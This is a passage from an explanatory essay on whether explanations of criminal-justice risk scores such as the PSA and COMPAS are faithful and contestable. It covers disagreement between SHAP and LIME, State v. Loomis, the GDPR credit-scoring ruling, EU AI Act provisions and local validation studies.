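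That answer shows that the model's output depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant. To test for systematic bias, they recommend statistics on large numbers of decisions.

For the 22-year-old, four single changes would lower the new-criminal-arrest score of 5:

| Single change | New total | New score |
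|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 or older | 5 | 4 |
| No pending charge at the time of arrest | 4 | 3 |
| No misdemeanour conviction | 6 | 4 |
| No missed court date in the past two years | 6 | 4 |

The distance formula cannot identify the nearest of these four changes. Most PSA factors are yes-or-no, and if more than half of defendants have the same answer, the median absolute deviation is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Counting the changed facts instead produces a four-way tie. Somebody has to choose which change to report, and the best choice depends on the reader. A defence lawyer should check the pending charge first, since it is the only entry whose correction would lower the score by two. The defendant can do nothing about any of the four before the hearing, so the aim of helping people get a better result next time suits loans better than criminal records.

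### Testing an explanation against the model

Anyone who can run the tool can verify a counterfactual by entering the changed facts and looking at the output. A feature attribution can't be checked this directly, because no single run of the model produces a feature's share of the score. Researchers have developed several indirect tests of faithfulness that don't involve judges or officers.

One test of an explanation removes the inputs it ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the model should do much worse without them than without inputs chosen at random. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a version that retrains the model after each removal, and point out that people explaining somebody else's model often cannot do this. Another version needs no retraining and shuffles one input at random among the cases. When Khalfa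 and colleagues did this in Ghent, the area's ethnic diversity ranked fourth, as it did by Shapley values, but it was in the top two by the training algorithm's own measure.

All three measures show that the burglary forecasts rely on ethnic diversity, and a police force would want to know about any such reliance. The exact rank of ethnic diversity among the inputs is less certain. If two inputs carry much the same information, shuffling one barely reduces accuracy because the model still has the other, so both can appear unimportant. Shuffling can also create map squares with combinations of values that could not exist.

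Another test is whether explanations are stable. Two defendants with nearly the same facts should get nearly the same explanation, and running the software twice should not change it. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this with a model that predicts income from American census data. Patel kept the model the same but grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before entering them, then explained the same 120 predictions with SHAP and LIME. Both methods use random sampling, so Patel first measured how much the explanations varied when the inputs stayed the same.

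SHAP's share for age changed by more than this noise in all six set-ups. Depending on the banding, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the share for age but kept the same predicted class. LIME's result for age changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six set-ups, but LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from one run to the next.

Some of the movement was justified because age really was contributing something different. With three equal bands, for example, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41. The order of importance barely changed, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. If the result carries over to criminal records, telling a judge that "age was among the main factors" is safer than giving a share to two decimal places.

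### When methods disagree

Researchers can also explain the same prediction with several methods and compare the explanations. Krishna and colleagues did this with records of 4,937 defendants from the public COMPAS data. They trained models on seven inputs to reproduce COMPAS's division of defendants into high and low risk, then applied six attribution methods to a neural network. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes.

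They compared the methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six methods make 15 pairs. Some pairs agreed closely, but for 10 of them the correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Sampling noise can't explain the negative correlations, because they calculated the Shapley values exactly, from all 128 combinations of inputs, and checked that the results of the sampling methods had settled. The methods disagreed about as much or more on the neural network as on a logistic regression, which suggests that explanations may become less dependable as models become more complex and people need explanations more.

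Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of these explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is worrying in a courtroom, because a judge who picks the explanation that feels right will rarely learn anything from it. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% described no way of resolving them.

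*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) repeated the comparison on COMPAS data and again found disagreement. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.43. The input that LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's list.

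Khalfa and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME on four predictions from one week in Ghent and found differences that would matter to a patrol. For the two squares that the model flagged, both methods identified street connectivity, ethnic diversity and the long-term trend as factors, but only SHAP also identified recent burglaries. Only an officer with the SHAP explanation would therefore know to look for signs of a current series of break-ins. Four predictions are too few to show how often the methods differ in this way.

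All of this assumes that whoever produces the explanation is trying to be accurate. But Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can manipulate explanation methods to give misleading results.

### Explanations of COMPAS that explain something else

The neural network in Krishna and colleagues' study put 84% of test defendants in the same risk group as COMPAS did. One of its seven inputs was whether the defendant reoffended in the following two years, which COMPAS could not have known. These differences are harmless in a study that only compares explanation methods, but they mean the explanations do not show how COMPAS reached its scores.

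Other studies replace COMPAS with their own model. In *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict reoffending from the same public data. Its accuracy was 65.6%, slightly below the 67.2% of a plain logistic regression. Shapley values showed that age and prior offences mattered most, and that the same number of prior offences added more to the predicted risk of black defendants than of white ones. The researchers also generated counterfactuals for 52 black defendants whom their model had wrongly rated high risk. On average, a low rating would have required fewer prior offences and a higher age, neither of which a defendant can bring about. Del Prete and colleagues accurately call their work an audit of the COMPAS dataset, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an audit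 of COMPAS itself.

This substitution is common because calculating $v(S)$ or searching for $x'$ requires running the model on facts that differ from the real ones. Outsiders have the COMPAS scores from Broward County, but they cannot run the tool. Anyone who applies these methods using only the public data must therefore build another model and explain that one. If that model predicts two-year reoffending, it may also contain the mistake that Barenstein found in ProPublica's files.

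Even a substitute that matched COMPAS much better would not be enough to explain COMPAS's scores. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. In Thackshanaramana's example, two models both rate a defendant high risk, one mainly because of prior convictions (38%) and the other mainly because of age (42%). Each explanation is correct for its own model. The explanations can differ because the models agree only on the final category, and can differ in the probabilities they assign and in how they would treat people with different characteristics.

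A court should therefore not accept a published study of this kind as evidence of why a particular defendant received a particular COMPAS score. The study may still be good evidence of what criminal records can predict, or of how an explanation method behaves. To explain the score itself, the court needs someone to run COMPAS on the defendant's answers. The court could ask the vendor to do that, or to let an independent expert submit altered answers and see how the score changes. Neither would require the vendor to publish the formula.

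### What defenders reply

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if both methods measure the same quantity against the same baseline, and that the most commonly reported comparisons don't meet this condition.

For the felony line in the PSA table, for example, three methods can give correct numbers that differ even in sign. A gradient method would give +1, because a felony conviction would add a point. A method that multiplies the gradient by the defendant's own value would give 0, because this defendant has no such conviction. The Shapley value in the table is −0.4, because the average defendant has more points on that line than this one does.

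This reply defends the methods well, but it is less reassuring for officials. They would see a single number beside "prior felony conviction" and would have to know which of the three questions it was meant to answer. A better method won't entirely remove this difficulty. The same paper cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all the properties on a short list that people would naturally want.

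*XALIGN* (2026), which compares explanation methods on weather and credit data, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a sign that an analyst should examine the case before acting. This seems sensible, but methods can agree and all be wrong, and two of the paper's three methods ought to agree anyway because both estimate Shapley values.

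Zocholl and colleagues call disagreement between these methods the major obstacle to using them in practice, and they don't expect a theoretical solution. They recommend combining several methods. They also recommend keeping explanations for police short, in plain language and with only one numerical measure, and training officers to read them. It's hard to combine several methods and keep the explanation that short on one screen. A police force could perhaps give the full comparison to its analysts and a single checked sentence to patrol officers.

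*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, which draws on work at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, offers the most modest defence. It treats a well-designed explanation as one of several influences that can move an official towards appropriate reliance. Ideally, the explanation gives the official grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or cross-check it. An analyst in Ghent who saw that a square's forecast rested on recent burglaries could look up the reports and check whether the burglaries happened there.

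## The case for explanations that a court can state and a defendant can challenge

An analyst who doubts a burglary forecast can look up the crime reports, but a defendant who doubts a risk score has to persuade a judge, and so needs something specific to dispute. Many lawyers therefore consider an explanation good enough if the judge can give it as a reason and the defendant can use it to find and contest a mistake. An explanation that leaves out most of a model's workings could meet this standard, even though a complete printout of the code might not.

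Judges already have to give reasons for their decisions. In Europe this duty is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A judge has to answer the arguments that could decide the case, though not every argument a party makes. The reasons help the losing side decide whether to appeal and give the higher court something to review. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that Article 6 also obliges a court to disclose the relevant documents it holds, but that no case has yet settled what either duty means for AI tools.

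A judge who relies on a risk score can easily satisfy the duty to give reasons in form only. A judge who cites "a high risk of reoffending, according to the assessment" has given a reason, but if nobody in court knows what raised the score, the defendant has no fact to dispute and the appeal court can review only the number.

### What contestation is for

Ljubiša Metikoš and Iris van Domselaar, legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, ask why a defendant should be able to contest a tool. Some theories of fair procedure value a challenge because it can correct an error, while others hold that people deserve a hearing even when it doesn't change the outcome.

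Those who care about errors disagree about how much correction a defendant is owed. For the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, good procedure minimizes the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. On this view, an explanation is worth providing only if it prevents more harm than it costs to produce, so a murder trial might justify one and a parking fine might not. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that software changes this calculation because a faulty tool repeats its error in every case. If one Dutch probation client had exposed the swapped formulas in Oxrec early, everyone assessed afterwards would have benefited.

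The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people have a moral right to win when the law is on their side, even if society as a whole is worse off. On this view, a court could not excuse a wrongful detention by pointing to the staff time the tool had saved. But Dworkin did not think anyone had a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left the democratic process to decide how much to spend on accuracy.

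The argument from dignity also has two versions. One treats the defendant as a rational person who should take part in a decision about their own life. The other, which Metikoš and van Domselaar call relational, holds that the way courts treat people shows them whether they count as equals. It draws on a large body of research in which people cared whether a procedure was fair, independently of the result.

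The two values lead to different conclusions when a score is correct. If staff have checked every line of the 22-year-old's PSA sheet and found no mistake, someone who values explanations only for catching errors has little reason to explain the 5 to this defendant. Someone who values dignity still has a reason, since the defendant faces stricter release conditions partly because of that number.

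### What kind of explanation contestation needs

Metikoš and van Domselaar use these theories to ask whether an explanation should be general or specific to the case, how faithful it must be, and whether a court should accept a less accurate tool to get one.

All the theories favour specific explanations over general ones. A defendant can do little at a hearing with the fact that a tool performed well in testing. But general information still matters when the tool itself is at fault. A Dutch probation client could not have learned from even a perfect breakdown of their own Oxrec score that the tool relied on old data about Swedish prisoners.

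The theories differ on how faithfully an explanation must reflect the way the score was computed. An unfaithful explanation is close to useless for correcting errors, because the defendant may spend the hearing attacking a factor that barely affected the score. A plausible account may be enough for participation, since it gives the defendant something to argue about. The relational theory may require even less, because some of its supporters hold that officials can convey trustworthiness without complete honesty, as long as people feel the officials care about treating them fairly.

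Metikoš and van Domselaar reject this last conclusion, even though they think the relational theory is the most promising. They worry that a friendly, readable explanation from a discriminatory tool could leave a defendant satisfied. They argue that explanations should be specific and faithful, and that people with little money, time or education should be able to use them. They seem right to insist on faithfulness, because misleading people is a poor way to respect them, even if it makes them feel respected.

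A faithful explanation may require an interpretable model, which may be somewhat less accurate. Under theories that aim at correct outcomes, a large loss of accuracy is unacceptable. Metikoš and van Domselaar would accept some loss, partly because they think defendants have a right to contest the tool whether or not doing so improves accuracy. They also argue that defendants who understand a score will correct mistakes in it, so courts may make more accurate decisions than they would with a slightly better but opaque model.

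This last argument assumes that defendants would catch enough errors to make up for any accuracy lost by using an interpretable model. In the Kentucky comparison, the best interpretable model was nearly as accurate as the best complex one, so they would not have to catch many. They would have to catch far more to make up for the lower accuracy of the three-line points table. The comparison used the records as they stood, so it doesn't show how many entries defendants could have corrected.

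Sceptics call the idea a "transparency fallacy" because most defendants and their lawyers are not computer scientists, so an explanation may give them a right they cannot use. Metikoš and van Domselaar take this objection seriously, and note that authorities often use such tools on people who can least afford an expert. The objection has more force against an explanation of a neural network than against a sheet of facts about the defendant, because a defendant needs no training to notice that the sheet lists someone else's conviction.

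### State v. Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, is the best-known ruling on whether a court may use a score that the defendant cannot inspect. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges.

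The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, with three bars showing Loomis's scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. All three were high. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them in sentencing. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences totalled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

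Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge who looks at the bars does not know how COMPAS compares a person with others, or even whether those others come from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret.
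- He had a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS describes groups.
- The tool took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which courts had kept presentence reports from defendants, the people best placed to correct them. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge. The assessment listed 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 previous arrests, and he could check them and argue that the resulting scores were wrong.

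That reply covers only part of the complaint. Even if Loomis had shown that he had 10 arrests rather than 12, he would have faced the same problem as Glenn Rodríguez, who could not show that the mistake on his form had affected his score.

On individual sentencing, the court held that a score could help a judge as long as it did not decide the matter. It found that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. (He brought no claim under the equal protection clause, which might have raised a harder question.)

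The court then limited what judges may do. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the score may not be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and tell the judge that:

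- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or computes scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately put minority offenders in higher risk groups
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
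- the developers did not design COMPAS for sentencing, but for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole

Judges must receive these warnings, but the warnings describe the tool in general and don't explain why Loomis was high on all three bars. They also give judges no way to adjust a score. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders' scores still doesn't know whether to discount a black defendant's 8, or by how much. The court expected the warnings to help judges give the scores the right weight, and researchers have since tested that assumption in an experiment.

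Loomis's judge had not seen most of these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge had said at a later hearing that it would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned the tool.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also said that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The vendor, then called Northpointe, had offered to file a brief, but the majority had refused it without giving a reason. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to take the case.

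### American rules that open up the calculation

In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals considered the case of a defendant whose risk assessment was made with a different tool from the one used on Loomis. The trial court had used the assessment to set the terms of his probation but had let him see only a summary page. The appeal court held that he should have been able to see the questions and answers behind it, which is roughly the access Loomis already had.

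A 2019 Idaho statute on pretrial tools addresses the problem Loomis complained about. It entitles a party to a criminal case to review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score, and neither the builder nor the user of a tool can invoke trade secrecy to prevent this. The public may also inspect the material used to build and validate the tool. A California law from the same year instead requires pretrial agencies to publish the items in their tools, the weight of each item, and validation studies.

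These laws add little for the PSA, because its points table is already public. They matter most for tools like COMPAS, but both laws cover scores before trial, while Loomis's complaint was about sentencing. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, several other states had laws that required or allowed judges to see a risk assessment at sentencing, but a duty to consider a score does not by itself give the defendant a right to an explanation of it.

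### A ten-euro phone contract

The most detailed European ruling on explanations concerns credit scoring, not crime. An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was good, so she had an obvious reason to ask why she was refused.

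An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that finding, was not sure what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used, and how, as summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court suggested that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because it would not be concise or intelligible to her.

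The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, or one taken from a substitute model that happens to give similar scores. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the same words from the judgment, together with a requirement that the information be easily accessible. But the ruling doesn't mention any measure of faithfulness. Explanation methods can give conflicting attributions for the same prediction, so a company could perhaps choose one and describe it as the procedure it applied. A counterfactual would leave the company less room to choose.

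The court also treated trade secrets differently than the Wisconsin court did. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically bar access when a trade secret is involved. Under such a procedure, a judge could have examined the COMPAS formula in private and told Loomis whether a correction would have changed his score.

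### The rules for police and criminal courts

CK's right does not carry over directly to a suspect, because the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR when police and criminal courts process data to investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The only safeguard it specifically requires is the right to have a human intervene. The directive mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. Its right of access also lacks an equivalent of the GDPR clause on "the logic involved", which was the basis for CK's claim.

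Both laws also cover only decisions made *solely* by automated means, which excludes those of a judge who reads a score along with a case file. A 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA may offer a way around this. The EU court treated the score itself as the automated decision because lenders drew heavily on it. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about a risk score that judges in a particular court almost always follow. The lawyer would need figures on how often judges override the tool, which courts do not always collect.

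Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a criminal activity. Many reoffending scores probably fall outside the ban, since the Act separately lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending, not solely through profiling, as "high-risk" and permits them under conditions. The ban also covers only predictions about people. A map of squares like the one CAS produced is neither banned nor on the high-risk list, so the Act gives residents of a flagged square no right to an explanation.

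For high-risk tools, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the police force or court that uses it (the "deployer") to interpret the output. Article 14 requires human oversight and specifically mentions automation bias. Only Article 86 gives the person affected a right, which is to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this right covers tools that merely assist a judge. The wording leaves open whether "main elements" includes how the tool computed the score, or only what the judge did with it.

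Most of this is not in force yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. The delay does not affect the ban in Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2025.

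It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, and a court may have to decide. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a defendant could argue that it has applied since 2 August 2026. A police force could reply that Chapter III also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and that the right in Article 86 cannot take effect until those rules apply.

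| Rule | Who is owed the explanation | What it must contain | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | The sentencing judge | Limits on use and five warnings about COMPAS | Since 2016 |
| Idaho statute on pretrial tools | The parties; the public for general material | The calculations and data behind the defendant's score | Since 2019 |
| California law on pretrial tools | The public | Items, weights and validation studies | Yes |
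| GDPR, as applied to CK | A person subject to a solely automated decision, outside criminal justice | Which data the company used, and the procedure it actually applied | Yes |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A person subject to a solely automated decision in criminal justice | No explanation in the binding text, only human intervention | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The police force or court using the tool | Instructions, accuracy, known limits and help with interpreting the output | From 2 December 2027 |
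| AI Act, Article 14 | The officials overseeing the tool | What they need to understand, question and override the output | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to test whether the recipient understood the explanation. The GDPR requires information to be intelligible, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to be comprehensible, but a provider can formally comply without showing the text to any judge or defendant. The technical standards that European bodies are writing for the AI Act could add a test. For now, an incomprehensible explanation usually goes unnoticed until someone complains, and people who don't understand an explanation will have trouble saying what is wrong with it.

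### Whether disclosure has exposed wrong inputs

If explanations help defendants correct errors, there should be cases in which one did, but well-documented examples are scarce. Rodríguez's case comes closest, but he found the wrong answer too late to change the parole decision. CK noticed that her good score conflicted with the refusal, which gave her reason to suspect an error but did not identify one. Inspectors, not probation clients, found the faults in Oxrec.

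This is weak evidence that challenging scores gets them corrected, though it doesn't show that errors are rare. Defendants cannot find errors in forms they never see. When a lawyer spots a wrong entry on a PSA sheet, staff can correct it at the hearing within minutes, and no published ruling will record it. Courts that already give defendants the full sheet could measure how often this happens by logging each correction and whether it changed the score.

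### Stated reasons and real ones

Critics of the legal view say that a stated reason may not be the real one, as Loomis's case illustrates. At sentencing, the judge listed the risk assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation, but at the later hearing said that the sentence would have been the same without it. Both statements may have been sincere, since people are often bad at knowing what influenced them. But a judge whose sentence is under attack also has an obvious motive to remember the score as unimportant. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had only the transcripts to go on, and it concluded that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight".

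One reply, which Metikoš and van Domselaar take from Zerilli and colleagues, is that courts have never required more from humans than reasons that can be stated and challenged. Upbringing or a bad mood may affect a judge's decision, but judgments don't mention them. The parties argue about the reasons the judge gives, and an appeal court reviews those reasons. Requiring an explanation to reveal a tool's true inner workings would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

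Letting a defendant challenge a stated explanation works well for a judge's reasons but much less well for explanations of a score. A judge's decision legally depends on the reasons given, whatever the motive was. If an appeal court finds that a reason is bad and no other reason supports the sentence, it sets the sentence aside. A score does not depend on its explanation. Suppose an unfaithful explanation attributes a defendant's high score mainly to a pending charge, when the tool really relied on age. The defendant proves that prosecutors had dropped the charge, and staff correct the entry, but the score stays almost the same, so the successful challenge does not help the defendant.

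The comparison with human judges supports different standards for judges and scores. A court can accept a judge's stated reasons and review whether they justify the decision, as it always has. But it should require any explanation of a score to be faithful, at least to the extent that correcting a fact it names changes the score as the explanation implies. Someone with access to the tool can test this, whereas nobody can run the same test on a judge's mind.

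A stricter duty to state reasons would also make it harder for judges to revise their account later. It could require them to record whether they used a tool, when they saw the score, whether it changed their initial view, and why they followed or overrode it. This goes a little further than Abrahamson's proposal. It would take time in busy courts, and judges might start copying a standard paragraph into every decision. Most judges also could not explain how a complex model works, and requiring them to try would make them answer for a company's product. The vendor or a court analyst could write the technical explanation once for each tool. The judge would then only have to explain what the score contributed to the decision. Loomis's judge would have had to do so at sentencing, before anyone had challenged the result.

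## The case for judging the tool by its results instead of its explanations

A score can be a poor predictor even when a judge can explain exactly what it contributed to a sentence. Some critics therefore think courts are wrong to ask for an explanation. They want to know how often the tool's predictions come true, for which groups they fail, and what happens to people when officials use them. Oxrec supports their case, because anyone who compared its predictions with later reoffending would probably have noticed that it usually underestimated the risk, even without seeing the formula.

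### What an explanation would have to do

Boris Babic, a philosopher and statistician, and Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023) that neither morality nor law should require an explanation unless it meets certain conditions. It should show people what to change next time, give the actual reasons for the output, and help people judge whether anyone deserves blame.

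Methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide all this, but Babic and Cohen argue that people instead get the kind of imitation that Rudin objects to. They illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school that admits students by their college grades and entrance test scores. On 150 invented applicants, a neural network makes 6 mistakes and a simple weighted sum makes 9, so the school picks the network and explains it with a straight-line approximation. The line matches the network well for average applicants but badly at the extremes. An applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. LIME would draw a new line for each applicant, but then applicants who compared their explanations could find that the school had given them incompatible rules.

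Their parole example is closer to the courts. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. But on other days the judge has released people without one. The clerk might equally have noticed that everyone who got parole that morning wore a blue T-shirt. Nobody would believe the T-shirt explanation, but the prisoner might well believe the diploma explanation and spend the next year studying to earn one.

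Babic and Cohen respond to the objection that this holds software to a higher standard than judges. They say the law is lenient with judges because people often cannot know their own motives, and nobody should have to do the impossible. That reason for leniency does not apply to an interpretable model, because it can show which inputs produced its output.

Like Rudin's argument, these arguments work less well against a counterfactual that someone has checked by rerunning the real tool. The demand for guidance also matters less before trial, since defendants cannot change their records before the hearing. Babic and Cohen are close to Rudin in wanting a strong presumption in favour of interpretable models, and they name criminal justice as a prime example of where it is worth giving up some accuracy for such a model. They don't conclude that courts should do without explanations.

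### Trusting a tool that nobody can explain

Three years later, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) went further in *Justifiability and AI*. They point out that people have trusted paracetamol for decades because of the trials and institutions behind it, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding can also destroy trust. Suppose a simple, public formula for allocating donor organs weighs all the right medical facts, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody should accept that formula, even though it is easy to understand.

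They conclude that people can trust a model they cannot explain if it is reliable and its pattern of benefits and harms has a good moral justification. Humans have to supply that justification, because an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish a fair pattern from an unfair one. In 2023, Babic and Cohen objected to defending a decision with reasons that did not produce it. The new paper allows such reasons as long as nobody presents them as the cause of the decision, which is how appeal courts already treat judges' reasons.

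The comparison with medicine sets a higher standard than most risk tools have met. A drug trial tests whether patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't. A validation study of a risk tool tests only whether the predicted outcome is more common among people with high scores than among people with low ones, which is more like checking that a thermometer works. A court that took the comparison seriously would also ask whether judges make better decisions when they see the scores.

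### What a court would get instead

To validate a tool locally, researchers take the people whom a court scored and then released, look up who missed a hearing or had a new arrest, and calculate the rate at each score. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did this for the PSA with 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. They counted any new arrest or criminal charge before the case ended as new criminal activity. Expressed per 100 released defendants, their results for the two ends of each scale are:

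| Outcome | Lowest-risk category | Highest-risk category |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest or charge | 92 | about 60 |
| New arrest or charge | 8 | about 40 |
| Appeared in court | 90 | 48.5 |
| Failed to appear | 10 | 51.5 |

The first two rows use the new-criminal-arrest score and the last two use the failure-to-appear score. In these districts, about 60 out of 100 defendants with the top score for new arrests had no new arrest or charge before trial, though a judge who sees that score might assume that the defendant will probably have one. These defendants were about five times as likely to have a new arrest or charge as people in the lowest category, so the score is informative. The points table doesn't include either of these facts, however clearly a court prints it.

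Outcome data can also test individual lines of the formula. Severson and colleagues describe an earlier study of Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which found that the PSA's age factors had almost no correlation with new arrests there. Age alone raised the 22-year-old's score from 4 to 5. The defence lawyer can see from the formula that age counts for two points, but needs a validation study to learn that those points may predict little in this county.

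The violence flag did worse. In a 2021 study of the same county, its AUC was 0.57, barely better than chance. New Orleans moves defendants up a release level because of this flag, so the city has good reason to check how the flag performs locally.

Results can also show whether each step on the scale adds the same amount of risk. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that each extra point on the new-arrest scale came with a roughly similar rise in failures, though the rise may differ slightly in the middle of the scale. It found weak evidence that the steps were uneven for missed hearings. Uneven steps would matter to a committee that tightens release conditions by one level per point.

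### Error rates by group

Validation can also compare groups, but "equally accurate" can mean different things. Suppose that half of all people whom a tool rates high are arrested again, and a fifth of those whom it rates low, and that this holds in both of two groups of 1,000. Group A simply has more people with high ratings. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 200 |
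| Rated high, not rearrested | 250 | 100 |
| Rated low | 500 | 800 |
| Rated low, not rearrested | 400 | 640 |
| Share of all people not rearrested whom the tool had rated high | 38% | 14% |

A rating means the same in both groups, so a judge has no reason to read it differently for a member of group A. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are nearly three times as likely as those in group B to have had a high rating. When groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both measures. A court that asks only for "the error rate by group" may therefore get whichever figure makes the tool look better.

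Many places cannot produce either figure reliably. In New Mexico, race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample, so Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups. Problems with jail records had already cut the sample from 53,268 potential cases. It is also unclear which two districts were studied, because the summary names the First and Thirteenth and the methods section names the First and Eleventh.

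Elsewhere the data are better but still limited. Policy Research compared demographic groups in a validation of the PSA with 4,570 cases from Pennington County, South Dakota. Only about 16% of people in Pierce County scored 5 or 6 for new arrests, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*. A small county that divides its high scorers by race may have very few people in each group. Pierce County also detained 36% of the people in the sample, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

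Results go out of date as well. The California law that requires pretrial agencies to publish their tools' weights also requires them to validate those tools regularly. Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation January 2023 revision* (2023) covers July 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic was changing crime and the courts, and warns that the defendants probably differed from those in an ordinary year.

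### Explanations as cover for the official

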